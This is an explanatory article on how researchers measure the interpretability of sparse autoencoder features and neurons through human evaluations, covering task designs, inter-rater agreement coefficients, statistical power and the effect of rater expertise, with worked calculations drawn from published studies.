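# Rater reliability, expertise and statistical power in human evaluations of neural network features

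## What raters are asked to judge and what a comparison claims

In a human evaluation of neural network features, people look at inputs that activate some part of a network and judge whether those inputs have anything in common. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, run these evaluations to learn whether a method splits a network into parts that a person can understand. They also use the scores to rank methods, which requires much stronger evidence.

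### Features and where they come from

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. Each neuron contributes one number to such a list, but many neurons have no single meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They hypothesize that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular weighted combination of many neurons. The word "feature" covers any unit whose activations researchers take to track a concept, whether it is a neuron, a channel of an image network, a direction, or an entry in a learned dictionary of directions.

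The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder converts an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, usually much longer than x, with no negative entries and nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

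Here d₁ is the direction of feature 1, and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, so the trained SAE represents each input with a few features from a large set, whose size the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. One of those features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

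Nobody gives an SAE a list of concepts to find, so its features can't be checked against known answers. Reconstruction error and sparsity are easy to compute, but neither measures whether a person can make sense of a feature. Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric that does, found none that satisfied them, and wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, still call human evaluation the gold standard. Language models now do most of the routine scoring, but Paulo and Belrose think those scores count only to the extent that they agree with human scores. Raters are supposed to judge coherence, which is how easily a person can see what a feature's activating examples have in common.

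### Four ways of asking

In an intruder test the rater picks the one example that does not belong with the others. A made-up question about a feature of a language model might look like this:

1. …the match was **postponed** until Thursday because of fog…
2. …she **put off** the dentist for the third time that spring…
3. …the ferry **docked** at noon and the passengers filed ashore…
4. …the committee **deferred** its vote to the next session…
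5. …the launch has **slipped** to early autumn, the company said…

Four of the snippets activate a feature that seems to track postponement, and the third is the intruder. It also has a highlighted word, so that the highlighting doesn't reveal the answer. Paulo and Belrose built each question this way, using four examples that activate the feature to a similar degree and a fifth that activates other features but not this one, with random words highlighted in the fifth. A feature's score is the share of its questions that the rater gets right. Random guessing would score 20% on average. The human raters, who were the authors themselves, averaged 65% over 56 features, scoring above 80% on a third of them and below 30% on one in seven.

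The construction of the intruder matters because a judge's failure to spot an intruder is weak evidence about the feature under test if that feature is also active in the intruder. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the test to a protein model, with a language model as the judge. The feature under test was active somewhere inside the intruder in 5.8% of the 5,640 trials, and for one feature this was true in 22 of 24 trials.

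Image researchers use a task called two-alternative forced choice. The rater sees reference images that show what a feature responds to, then picks which of two new images activates the feature more, so guessing scores 50%. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used the task to compare two kinds of reference image. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images optimised to activate the feature, and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. The task suits people who have never heard of activations. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) gave a variant to 323 paid online crowdworkers and simply asked which image a machine "favored".

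Other researchers ask for a rating on a scale. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) had raters study a feature's activating examples, write an explanation if they could find one, and label the feature interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), crowdworkers saw the ten images that most activated a neuron and rated how far they agreed with a description of it, on a five-point scale. They chose "Agree" or better in 76.4% of cases for neurons trained to match a chosen concept and in 65.2% for ordinary neurons. But the ordinary neurons had no assigned concept, and an automatic tool supplied their descriptions, so part of the gap may come from poor descriptions.

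In the fourth task, raters mark which inputs match a written description, without judging whether it fits the feature. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) asked crowdworkers, for example, to select all images that contain a ground beetle, and paid them five cents for about 15 seconds' work. It then checked how well their marks correlate with the feature's real activations. A shortcut is to show raters only inputs that activate the feature strongly and count how many match the description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls this perhaps the most common way to evaluate descriptions, but it would accept "animal" as a description of a feature that responds only to beetles.

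### From topic models to network features

The intruder test predates SAEs. *Reading Tea Leaves*, by Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, introduced it in 2009 for topic models, which are statistical models that sort the vocabulary of a text collection into themes. Raters saw six words in shuffled order: the five most probable words of a topic and an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people immediately spot "apple" among five animals, for example. Eight Mechanical Turk workers answered each item, and a topic's score was the share of the eight who found the intruder. For one topic of political words, seven workers picked the intruder, "taxis", giving a score of 87.5%.

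Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The models that best predicted unseen text often had less coherent topics, so predictive performance, the standard criterion, was a poor guide to what people could understand. Developers responded by adopting automatic coherence scores and eventually stopped using human raters. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues surveyed forty papers on neural topic models and found that none included a human evaluation of coherence. When they ran one, there was a clear winner among three models by the automatic score, but not by human judgment. The human results also differed by task, with a neural model doing better on the intruder test and a classical one doing better on ratings. A finding that one method is "more coherent" can therefore depend on which task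 the researchers chose.

Researchers later applied the test to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, and then to features inside networks. Paulo and Belrose replaced the single words with text snippets because many SAE features respond to several tokens in a context, often adjacent ones.

### What a comparison claims

Studies of this kind have a nested structure. A method produces trained dictionaries, a dictionary contains features, researchers write one or more questions about a feature, and one or more raters answer each question. A judgment is one rater's answer to one question about one feature. All these levels are present in the study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which tested the Gated SAE, a design that separates detecting whether a feature is active from estimating how strongly it is active.

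| Level | What it is | In the study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The procedure under comparison | Gated SAE against a baseline SAE |
| Trained dictionary | The result of one training run at one place in one network | 54: two methods at 27 places in two language models |
| Feature | One entry of a dictionary | 342, drawn at random |
| Question | One set of examples shown to a rater | One per feature |
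| Rater | The person who answers | 5 for one language model, 7 for the other |

Such a study usually concludes, without qualification, that features from method A are more coherent than those from method B. This claim covers the thousands of features that nobody looked at and people who did not take part in the study. Because it is about the methods rather than two particular dictionaries, it also covers training runs that nobody carried out.

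Generalizing from a sample is easiest to defend for features, because researchers can draw them at random, and harder to defend for raters. Bricken and colleagues based their human comparison of features with neurons on 162 items and a single rater, one of the authors, who did not know which items were which. The median neuron scored 0 on his rubric and the median feature interval (a band of activation strengths that he scored separately) scored 12, where anything above 8 meant quite interpretable. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in which features he drew, and a language model's scores pointed the same way. But with only one rater, we cannot tell whether other people would have seen as wide a gap.

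Researchers most easily forget the variation between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features in a small language model and only 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found less variation when they trained 96 SAEs on the same activations of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, though they used a looser matching rule as well as a different model. Average coherence may not change from run to run, since two dictionaries with different features could be equally easy to read. But features that reappeared in nearly every run also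 earned higher automatic interpretability scores, so a run that happened to produce more unstable features could well look worse. Researchers who train only one dictionary per method therefore cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the method or from chance variation between runs.

The choice of examples also adds variation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this for language-model judges. For one common score on one model, the random draw of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Averages over many features were more stable than the scores of individual features, so comparisons of methods may be less affected. Human raters may be affected too, because they see the same sort of draw.

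### Standard error, significance and power

A hypothetical study compares 100 features from method A with 100 from method B. A different rater answers one intruder question about each feature. The raters find the intruder for 70 of A's features and 60 of B's, a gap of 10 percentage points.

Other features and other raters would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured value and the value that an infinitely large study of the same kind would give. For a share p of correct answers among n independent answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.6 percentage points for A and 4.9 for B. For the gap between A and B, it is √(4.6² + 4.9²), or 6.7 points. The formula applies only to independent answers, and several answers about the same feature are not independent if features differ in how coherent they are.

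A significance test assumes that the two methods do not differ and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. The gap here is 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 14% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result significant when this figure, the p-value, is below 5%. That requires a gap of about two standard errors, or 13 points here, so the made-up study has not shown that A is better. Under this convention, about one in twenty comparisons of equally good methods will still give a significant result, which is called a false positive.

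Suppose the true scores are 70% and 60%. A study of this size would reach the 13-point threshold for significance only about 32% of the time. This percentage is the study's statistical power, the probability of finding a significant difference when a difference of a stated size exists. With 400 features per method and a different rater for each feature, the standard error would halve and the power would rise to about 85%. If a study with low power finds no significant difference, it therefore hasn't shown that the two methods are equal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found an advantage of 0.13 points for Gated features on a 0–2 scale, with a p-value of 6%, and described them only as at least comparable to the baseline. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that they needed at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic for 90% power, and by that standard judged the eight used by Chang and colleagues too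 few.

A standard error reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Borowski and colleagues report scores of 82 ± 4% and 92 ± 2%, where the margin is two standard errors, calculated from ten participants' average scores. This margin describes how much the scores would vary with ten other people. Researchers would need to measure separately how much the scores would vary with other features, or with a network other than the one image classifier tested.

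## Agreement between raters and what it measures

When only one person rates each feature, researchers cannot tell whether a feature is confusing or the rater misunderstood it. If two or more people rate the same features, researchers can measure inter-rater agreement, the extent to which the raters give the same answers. Statisticians have proposed many coefficients for this. It matters which one a study reports, because for the same set of answers one coefficient can be near 0.9 and another near 0.4.

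### Agreement on categories

Percent agreement is the share of features to which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters who favour one answer: if both call nearly everything interpretable, they will agree on nearly everything, even if neither looks at the examples. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the percent agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept the same proportions of "yes" and "no" but assigned them to the features at random. To get pₑ, we multiply the two raters' proportions for each answer and add the products. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

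Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense on a graded scale. Weighted kappa takes their size into account:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With the common quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance between the two grades, so "no" against "yes" gets a penalty four times as large as "no" against "maybe". Suppose two raters grade 100 features. They agree on 20 as "no", 20 as "maybe" and 30 as "yes". They split between "no" and "maybe" on 10 and between "maybe" and "yes" on 20, and each rater gives the higher grade in half of each group. Plain kappa is 0.54, while weighted kappa is 0.76 because every disagreement is between neighbouring grades.

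Cohen's kappa covers only two raters who both judge every feature. Crowdsourced studies rarely look like that, and Krippendorff's alpha suits them better because it allows any number of raters and missing answers. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between answers about the same feature, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between answers drawn from the whole pool, regardless of feature. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, for example as 0 or 1 for unordered labels and as a squared difference for scores. For two raters with similar habits, alpha and kappa are nearly equal, and *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* uses the name "kappa" for both.

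### The prevalence problem

Kappa depends on both how often the raters agree and how common each answer is. In both columns below, two raters agree on 90 of 100 features, and each rater answers "yes" in five of the ten disagreements.

| | Half called interpretable | 90% called interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 85 |
| Both say no | 45 | 5 |
| Raters disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
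| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the right-hand column, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. With 90 joint "yes" answers, no joint "no" and the same ten disagreements, it would be slightly negative. Real data can be just as lopsided. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes but had a kappa of only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes". In the paper's rebalanced version, with 27 "yes" and 26 "no" agreements, kappa rises to 0.77. Krippendorff's alpha does not solve the problem, since it is 0.45 for the right-hand column. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, all kappa-like measures share the problem.

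Some statisticians therefore prefer coefficients that depend less on prevalence. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is 2pₒ − 1 for two categories, so it gives 0.80 in both columns. AC1 defines chance agreement differently and gives 0.80 in the first column and 0.88 in the second. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement where kappa fell sharply.

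But the low kappa is informative. In the right-hand column, 15 features got a "no" from at least one rater, but only 5 got one from both. If one rater rejects a feature, the chance that the other does too is 50%, compared with 90% in the left-hand column. This difference, which the adjusted coefficients would not show, is a problem for a researcher who wants to discard the bad features, but less of a problem for one who only wants the overall share of interpretable features. Publishing the counts is safest, because readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they need.

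Prevalence also makes it risky to compare kappas between methods. Suppose two raters each misjudge 5% of any method's features, and their errors are independent. Their kappa will be about 0.81 for a method if half of its features are truly interpretable, but about 0.61 for a better method if 90% are.

### Agreement on scores

For numerical scores the standard coefficient is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It starts from the idea that a score is the sum of an overall average, something due to the feature, something due to the rater's general strictness, and random error. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much each part contributes. There are two main versions for a single rater:

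ICC for absolute agreement = V(feature) / [V(feature) + V(rater) + V(error)]

ICC for consistency = V(feature) / [V(feature) + V(error)]

If one rater gives four features 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the consistency ICC is 1, because the raters order and space the features identically. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a consistency value well above the absolute one suggests that some raters are systematically stricter.

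Whether a comparison of methods needs consistency or absolute agreement depends on who rated which features. If every rater scores equally many features from both methods, differences in strictness between raters cancel out, and consistency is enough. If different people rated each method, a strict group could make its method look worse, so absolute agreement matters. When each crowdworker sees only some of the features, researchers usually use a one-way ICC, which doesn't separate differences in strictness from random error.

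One-versus-rest rank correlation is a simpler option for large panels. It correlates each rater's ranking of the features with the ranking by the average score of all the other raters, then averages these correlations. A rater's strictness does not affect the result because only the order counts. Hoyle and colleagues obtained 0.75 this way for crowdworkers' judgments of topics, and mention a value of 0.7 from an earlier study.

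| What the raters produce | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Yes or no for each feature, or for each input that may match a description | Cohen's kappa for two raters, Krippendorff's alpha for more, with the counts |
| Yes, maybe or no; a rating on a five-point scale | Weighted kappa for two raters, alpha or ICC for more |
| Share of intruder or two-alternative questions answered correctly for each feature | ICC, or the correlation between two raters' scores |
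| A ranking of features by a large panel | One-versus-rest rank correlation |

In intruder tests, agreement on single answers adds little information beyond accuracy, because two raters who both find the intruder necessarily agree. Agreement on a wrong answer is more informative, because it suggests that one of the activating examples looks out of place or that something irrelevant misled both raters.

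Raters' scores can also be close together when their agreement is barely better than chance. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) asked nine people with different levels of expertise to rate a system's answers to questions about the components of an image network. The raters judged answers rather than features, but the statistics work the same way. Two raters' scores on a five-point scale were identical 32% of the time and at most one point apart 78% of the time, which Chouman and colleagues call strong practical agreement. Yet the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.066 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02.

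The average score was 4.0, and when scores bunch together like that, raters will often come within one point of each other by chance. If two raters ignored the answers and drew scores at random, with 35% fives, 40% fours, 17% threes, 6% twos and 2% ones, they would match exactly 32% of the time and come within one point 75% of the time.

Chouman and colleagues attribute the low coefficients to differences in strictness, since their experts gave scores 0.4 points lower than beginners did on average. That gap is too small to explain much. The averages of the three expertise groups have a variance of about 0.05, compared with 0.94 for the made-up scores above, so removing the differences between groups would raise the ICC only from 0.066 to about 0.07. Individual raters may differ more than group averages do, but Chouman and colleagues do not report a consistency ICC, which would show this.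 The answers may also have hardly differed in quality, which would make the ICC low however careful the raters were, for much the same reason that kappa falls when nearly every feature is interpretable.

### One rater or the average of several

An average of several raters is more reliable than any one of them, because their random errors partly cancel while the differences between features remain. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

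R = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

With r = 0.5, the formula gives a reliability of 0.67 for two raters and 0.83 for five. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports ICCs for the accuracy of chatbot answers of 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the average of three, and for their quality of 0.524 and 0.768. Applied to the single-rater values, the formula gives the same three-rater values to three decimals. Adding raters is a poor remedy when the reliability of one rater is very low. Starting from the 0.066 reported by Chouman and colleagues, it would take 57 raters per answer to reach 0.8.

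A study should therefore say whether its coefficient describes one rater or an average of several, since the same data can give 0.5 for one rater and 0.83 for the average of five. One-versus-rest correlation mixes the two by comparing one rater with the average of the others. If all raters are equally reliable, it should equal the square root of r × R, where r is the correlation between two individual raters and R is the reliability of the others' average. Hoyle and colleagues had at least fifteen raters per topic, so their one-versus-rest correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.6 between two individual crowdworkers. This conversion is rough because the formula assumes ordinary correlations and they used rank correlations.

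The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that raters make their errors independently. If most of them misunderstand the instructions in the same way, averaging fifty ratings will not remove the error, and the coefficient will still be high.

### What "substantial" agreement means

Researchers often translate coefficients into words. The most popular scheme comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappas from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial and above 0.8 almost perfect. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* uses this scheme but notes that Landis and Koch admitted the divisions were arbitrary. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* presents it alongside a stricter scheme by McHugh, which calls 0.40 to 0.59 weak and 0.60 to 0.79 moderate.

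People use these words loosely. For example, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.576 between two annotators of SAE features and calls the agreement substantial. A kappa of 0.576 is moderate on the Landis–Koch scale and weak on McHugh's. With only 40 features, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.78, which covers everything from "fair" to "substantial" on the Landis–Koch scale.

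Even if kappa were known exactly, it would not justify a label that applies in every setting. Agreement between the hypothetical raters with 5% errors drops from "almost perfect" to nearly "moderate" when the features get better. Agreement between the raters who graded 100 features as "no", "maybe" or "yes" is moderate by plain kappa and substantial by weighted kappa. Agreement high enough to compare the averages of two large sets of features may be far too low to decide which individual features to trust.

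### The agreement found for SAE features

Liu and colleagues built an AI agent that writes explanations of SAE features. For each feature, it describes the inputs that activate the feature, the words that become more likely when researchers strengthen it, and the connection between the two. One feature responds to words about tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai. Two researchers with experience of SAEs judged 40 features without seeing each other's answers or the automatic scores.

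The annotators agreed well on how plausible the explained connection was. Their ratings on a five-point scale had a rank correlation of 0.87 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84. When Liu and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a pass, the annotators agreed on 37 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.83. They agreed less on whether the inputs and outputs shared the same meaning, had different but related meanings, or had no established connection. They chose the same label for 28 features, with a kappa of 0.576.

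The weighted score of 0.84 and the unweighted score of 0.58 are not on the same scale, because near misses can't get partial credit when labels are unordered. Part of the gap is real, though. A kappa of 0.576 with 70% agreement implies 29% chance agreement, but chance agreement cannot fall below a third if two people use three labels in the same proportions. The annotators must therefore have used the labels in different proportions, which suggests that they drew the lines between the categories in different places. Clearer definitions might fix this, whereas adding more raters of the same kind would mostly average over the differences.

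The plausibility figures may also be higher than a random sample would give, because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose features with low, middle and high automatic scores. This is a sensible way to test whether people can tell good explanations from bad ones, but it increases the differences between features, which raises the correlation. In the full set of 250 features, 80% passed all the automatic criteria, so most explanations there were probably more alike.

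The most direct evidence on the coherence of the features themselves comes from Paulo and Belrose's intruder test. Two human labelers answered three to five questions about each of 40 features, and their scores correlated at 0.87, which is higher than so few questions per feature should allow.

Suppose a labeler would find the intruder in 60% of all possible questions about a feature. Over four questions the measured share has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 4), or 24 percentage points. Two labelers who answer different questions will thus often get quite different scores for the same feature, even if they are equally skilled. The highest correlation to expect between them is

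V / (V + N/m)

where V is the between-feature variance (how much the features differ in their true success rates), N is the average of p(1 − p) over the features' true success rates p, and m is the number of questions per feature.

The scores on Paulo and Belrose's larger set of 56 features allow a rough estimate of V. They averaged 65%, with a third above 80% and one in seven below 30%. If the rest were spread evenly between 30% and 80%, the standard deviation was about 25 points. Some of that is noise, since each feature had only 10 to 20 questions, and removing it leaves about 23 points. Squaring 0.23 gives a V of about 0.053, so N is 0.65 × 0.35 − 0.053, or about 0.175.

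| Questions per feature | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.82 |

The calculation assumes that the labelers answered separate random draws of questions, that both had the same true success rate on any given feature, and that the 40 features were about as varied as the 56. If the labelers found different features difficult, the ceiling would be lower. Luck is unlikely to explain the 0.87, because with 40 features and a true correlation of 0.60, the measured value would exceed 0.77 only about one time in forty. The 40 features could have been more varied, but to reach 0.87 with five questions, their success rates would need a standard deviation of about 36 points, so nearly every feature would have to be either close to guessing level or almost perfectly clear.

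Both labelers probably saw the same questions, though Paulo and Belrose do not say so. An easy intruder would then raise both scores and a hard one would lower both, so the ceiling would no longer apply. In that case, 0.87 shows that two people respond alike to the same questions, but not that a feature would get a similar score on new questions, which a comparison of methods also requires. Paulo and Belrose could test this by giving each labeler a separate draw of questions about the same features.

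### Studies that cannot measure agreement

Several human evaluations of SAEs cannot report agreement between raters because each feature received only one verdict. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this design. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which compared three types of SAE, apparently did too, with each of its five raters judging features from every SAE in random order. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 features per SAE together and reached a single verdict on each through discussion. They acknowledged that they had probably accepted some features that mix several meanings and missed some abstract ones.

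Using one rater per feature makes sense because raters' time is limited and a new feature usually adds more information than a second opinion on an old one. Giving every rater features from every method also stops a strict rater from biasing the comparison between methods. But with only one rating per feature, readers can't tell how noisy the labels are, which matters most when a study finds no difference. *Jumping Ahead* concluded that its three types of SAE were similarly interpretable, but ratings that were mostly noise could have produced the same result. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, complains that many studies do not address how rater reliability affects the power of their later tests. A compromise that takes little extra rater time is to give a random subset of the features to two raters each and the rest to one.

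### Why agreement is not validity

A measurement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Raters can agree perfectly on something else.

Paulo and Belrose's test may cause such an error because it highlights random tokens in the intruder. The intruder has as many highlighted tokens as the other snippets have on average, but they may be more scattered. If four snippets each have a neat highlighted phrase and the fifth has highlights on a comma, an article and half a word, a rater can pick the fifth without knowing what the feature tracks. A second rater would pick it too, so accuracy and agreement would both be high. Nobody has shown that their labelers did this. As a simple control, researchers could replace every word with a blank, keep the highlighting, and see whether people still find the intruder.

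Plausibility ratings have a different weakness. One feature in Liu and colleagues' study responds to the word "alone" and promotes words such as "horrible" and "cruel". The agent explained this link by saying that isolation evokes strongly negative feelings. Two raters may well find this convincing because the association is familiar to both. Their agreement is evidence that people like them find the explanation convincing, but much weaker evidence that the network makes the same connection.

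Raters can also agree and still miss a real pattern. Hoyle and colleagues describe two topics from *New York Times* articles, one with words such as "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", and the other with words such as "condolences", "esteemed" and "board of directors". These words are typical of property listings and death notices, so both topics correspond to something real in the newspaper. For each topic, only 23% of crowdworkers found the intruder, compared with the 17% expected from guessing among six words. Yet when crowdworkers rated the death-notice topic directly, it scored 2.6 out of 3.

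## Whether experts judge features differently from crowdworkers

Raters can be experts in at least three ways. Machine-learning researchers know how neural networks work and what their features tend to look like. Pathologists know the subject of a feature that responds to tumour tissue, even if they know nothing about networks. Authors who rate the features in their own paper know the task because they wrote the questions and chose the intruders. Because papers tend to call all of these people experts, and many raters have two kinds of knowledge, it is hard to tell which kind changed their answers.

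Expertise changes the result of a comparison between two methods only if it helps more with one method's features than with the other's. If experts find 5% more intruders for both methods, their scores are higher, but the gap between the methods stays the same.

### Knowledge of neural networks

Borowski and colleagues compared experts with lay people in a second experiment on synthetic images and photographs. Ten experts and 13 lay people each made 160 choices about channels of an image network, and both groups saw the same images. The experts knew or had worked with convolutional networks, the type of network in the study. The lay participants heard only that a computer program has "favorite images". Borowski and colleagues had expected the groups to differ in accuracy but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). Among the experts, there was also no clear trend in accuracy with experience.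 With synthetic images, more experienced experts did worse in one experiment and better in the other, though some of these subgroups contained a single person.

As with any non-significant result, the true difference could still be fairly large. The test statistic, F, was 0.6, and its square root is the gap between the groups divided by the standard error of that gap:

gap / standard error = √0.6 ≈ 0.77

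To turn this into percentage points, suppose that individual participants' average scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. With groups of 10 and 13, the standard error of the gap is 5 × √(1/10 + 1/13), or 2.1 points, and the measured gap is about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.08 standard errors in each direction (slightly more than two, because the groups are small), from −2.7 to 6.0 points. The group that did better in the experiment could therefore really be anywhere from almost 3 points worse to 6 points better.

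To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers need a different test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, based on how small a difference between methods they want to detect. They then usually run two one-sided tests, a procedure Donald Schuirmann discussed in a 1987 paper on drug bioavailability. One test must rule out that the experts are better by more than the margin, and the other that they are worse by more than that. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin in both directions.

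With a margin of 3 points and the same standard deviation as before, 23 people are too few. The 90% interval would extend 3.6 points in each direction, so the test would fail even if the two groups had the same average. If the groups really are equally accurate, a study needs about 50 people in each to have an 80% chance of passing.

Borowski and colleagues' data are more informative about the gap between methods. Photographs beat synthetic images by a wide margin (F = 230.2), and a test of whether this advantage differed between experts and lay people gave F = 0.4. Both statistics rest on the same estimate of random variation, so we can use them to calculate how much the advantage differed between the groups, as a share of its average size:

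2 × √0.4 / √230.2 ≈ 0.08

The factor of 2 appears because the difference between two groups' advantages has twice the standard error of their average. The advantage thus differed by about 8% between the groups, with a 95% interval from 36% in the same direction to 19% in the opposite direction. If photographs were 15 points better on average, experts and lay people would disagree about the size of the advantage by no more than about 5 points. Knowledge of networks therefore made little difference to this comparison and couldn't plausibly have reversed it. But a disagreement of 5 points could easily reverse the order of two SAE designs that are only 2 points apart.

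These lay participants also had much more help than crowdworkers usually get. The first author explained the task to each of them in person and made sure they understood it. They sat in a darkened room using a chin rest, and after every choice they learned whether it was correct. Several said this feedback had taught them new strategies.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* describes a repeat of the comparison with 260 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image. They chose correctly 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. Photographs had also worked better in the original laboratory experiment, where all ten participants were experts.

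The size of the gap replicated less well. Measured in accuracy, the gap was 2.1 times as large among the crowdworkers as in the laboratory, but measured in odds it was only 1.35 times as large. The choice of measure matters because the laboratory experts got 92% right with photographs, which left little room for a larger gap in accuracy. Since the setting, the number of questions and the design changed along with the raters, we can't attribute the rest of the difference to expertise.

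### Familiarity with the task

The same paper introduced a harder task. Participants saw two copies of one image, each with a single-coloured square over a different part, and chose the copy that activated the channel more. To find out how well anyone could do, the two first authors, Roland Zimmermann and Judy Borowski, took the test themselves. Each gave 900 answers, covering all 18 main questions in each of ten image sets under all five conditions. They scored 1 to 6% better than the crowdworkers who remained after exclusion rules had removed people who seemed careless.

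This advantage is small in absolute terms, but the task left little room for a large one. Crowdworkers got about 67% right with reference images and 60% without them, so an advantage of 6 points would be almost as large as the whole benefit of seeing the images. In both groups, however, the different kinds of reference image led to similar scores, so the comparison of methods gave the same result.

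Zimmermann and Borowski knew about networks, had designed the task and were certainly trying. They had also seen the images before, because they first labelled the main object in each one and then went through the same images once per condition. These advantages should all have raised their scores, so the 1 to 6% is probably close to the most that network knowledge and task familiarity together can add on this task. With only two raters, though, the figure also depends on their individual ability.

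Familiarity may matter more for features of language models. A typical language model processes text from left to right, so a feature's activation on a highlighted word can depend only on that word and the text before it. Raters who don't know this may look for the cause in the words that follow. Researchers who have looked at hundreds of features also recognise common types, such as a feature that is active on the second half of a particular word. Paulo and Belrose had this kind of practice when they found the intruder 65% of the time, and a lay panel might well have scored lower on the same features. Lower scores for every method would not in themselves bias a comparison, but if lay raters are close to guessing for all methods, they can't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

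Authors also have a reason to hope that one method does better. Bricken and colleagues hid which method each item came from, but this works only if raters can't recognise a method's features by how they look, and the people who know the method best are the most likely to recognise them.

### Crowdworkers who were researchers

The word "crowdworker" can refer to a person with relevant training. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people they called crowdworkers to rate features and neurons of a small language model from 0 to 100. They recruited these raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety.

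Some of the items were chosen at random. Others were the 30 features or neurons that most influenced a particular behaviour, either making a verb agree with its subject or guessing a person's profession from a biography.

| How the researchers chose the items | Average rating of neurons | Average rating of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Influence on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
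| Influence on guessing professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

SAE features scored at least 20 points higher than neurons in every row. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of raters "certainly influenced our results" and expect a random sample of people would have given more variable ratings. Greater variability alone would make the averages less precise without moving them up or down.

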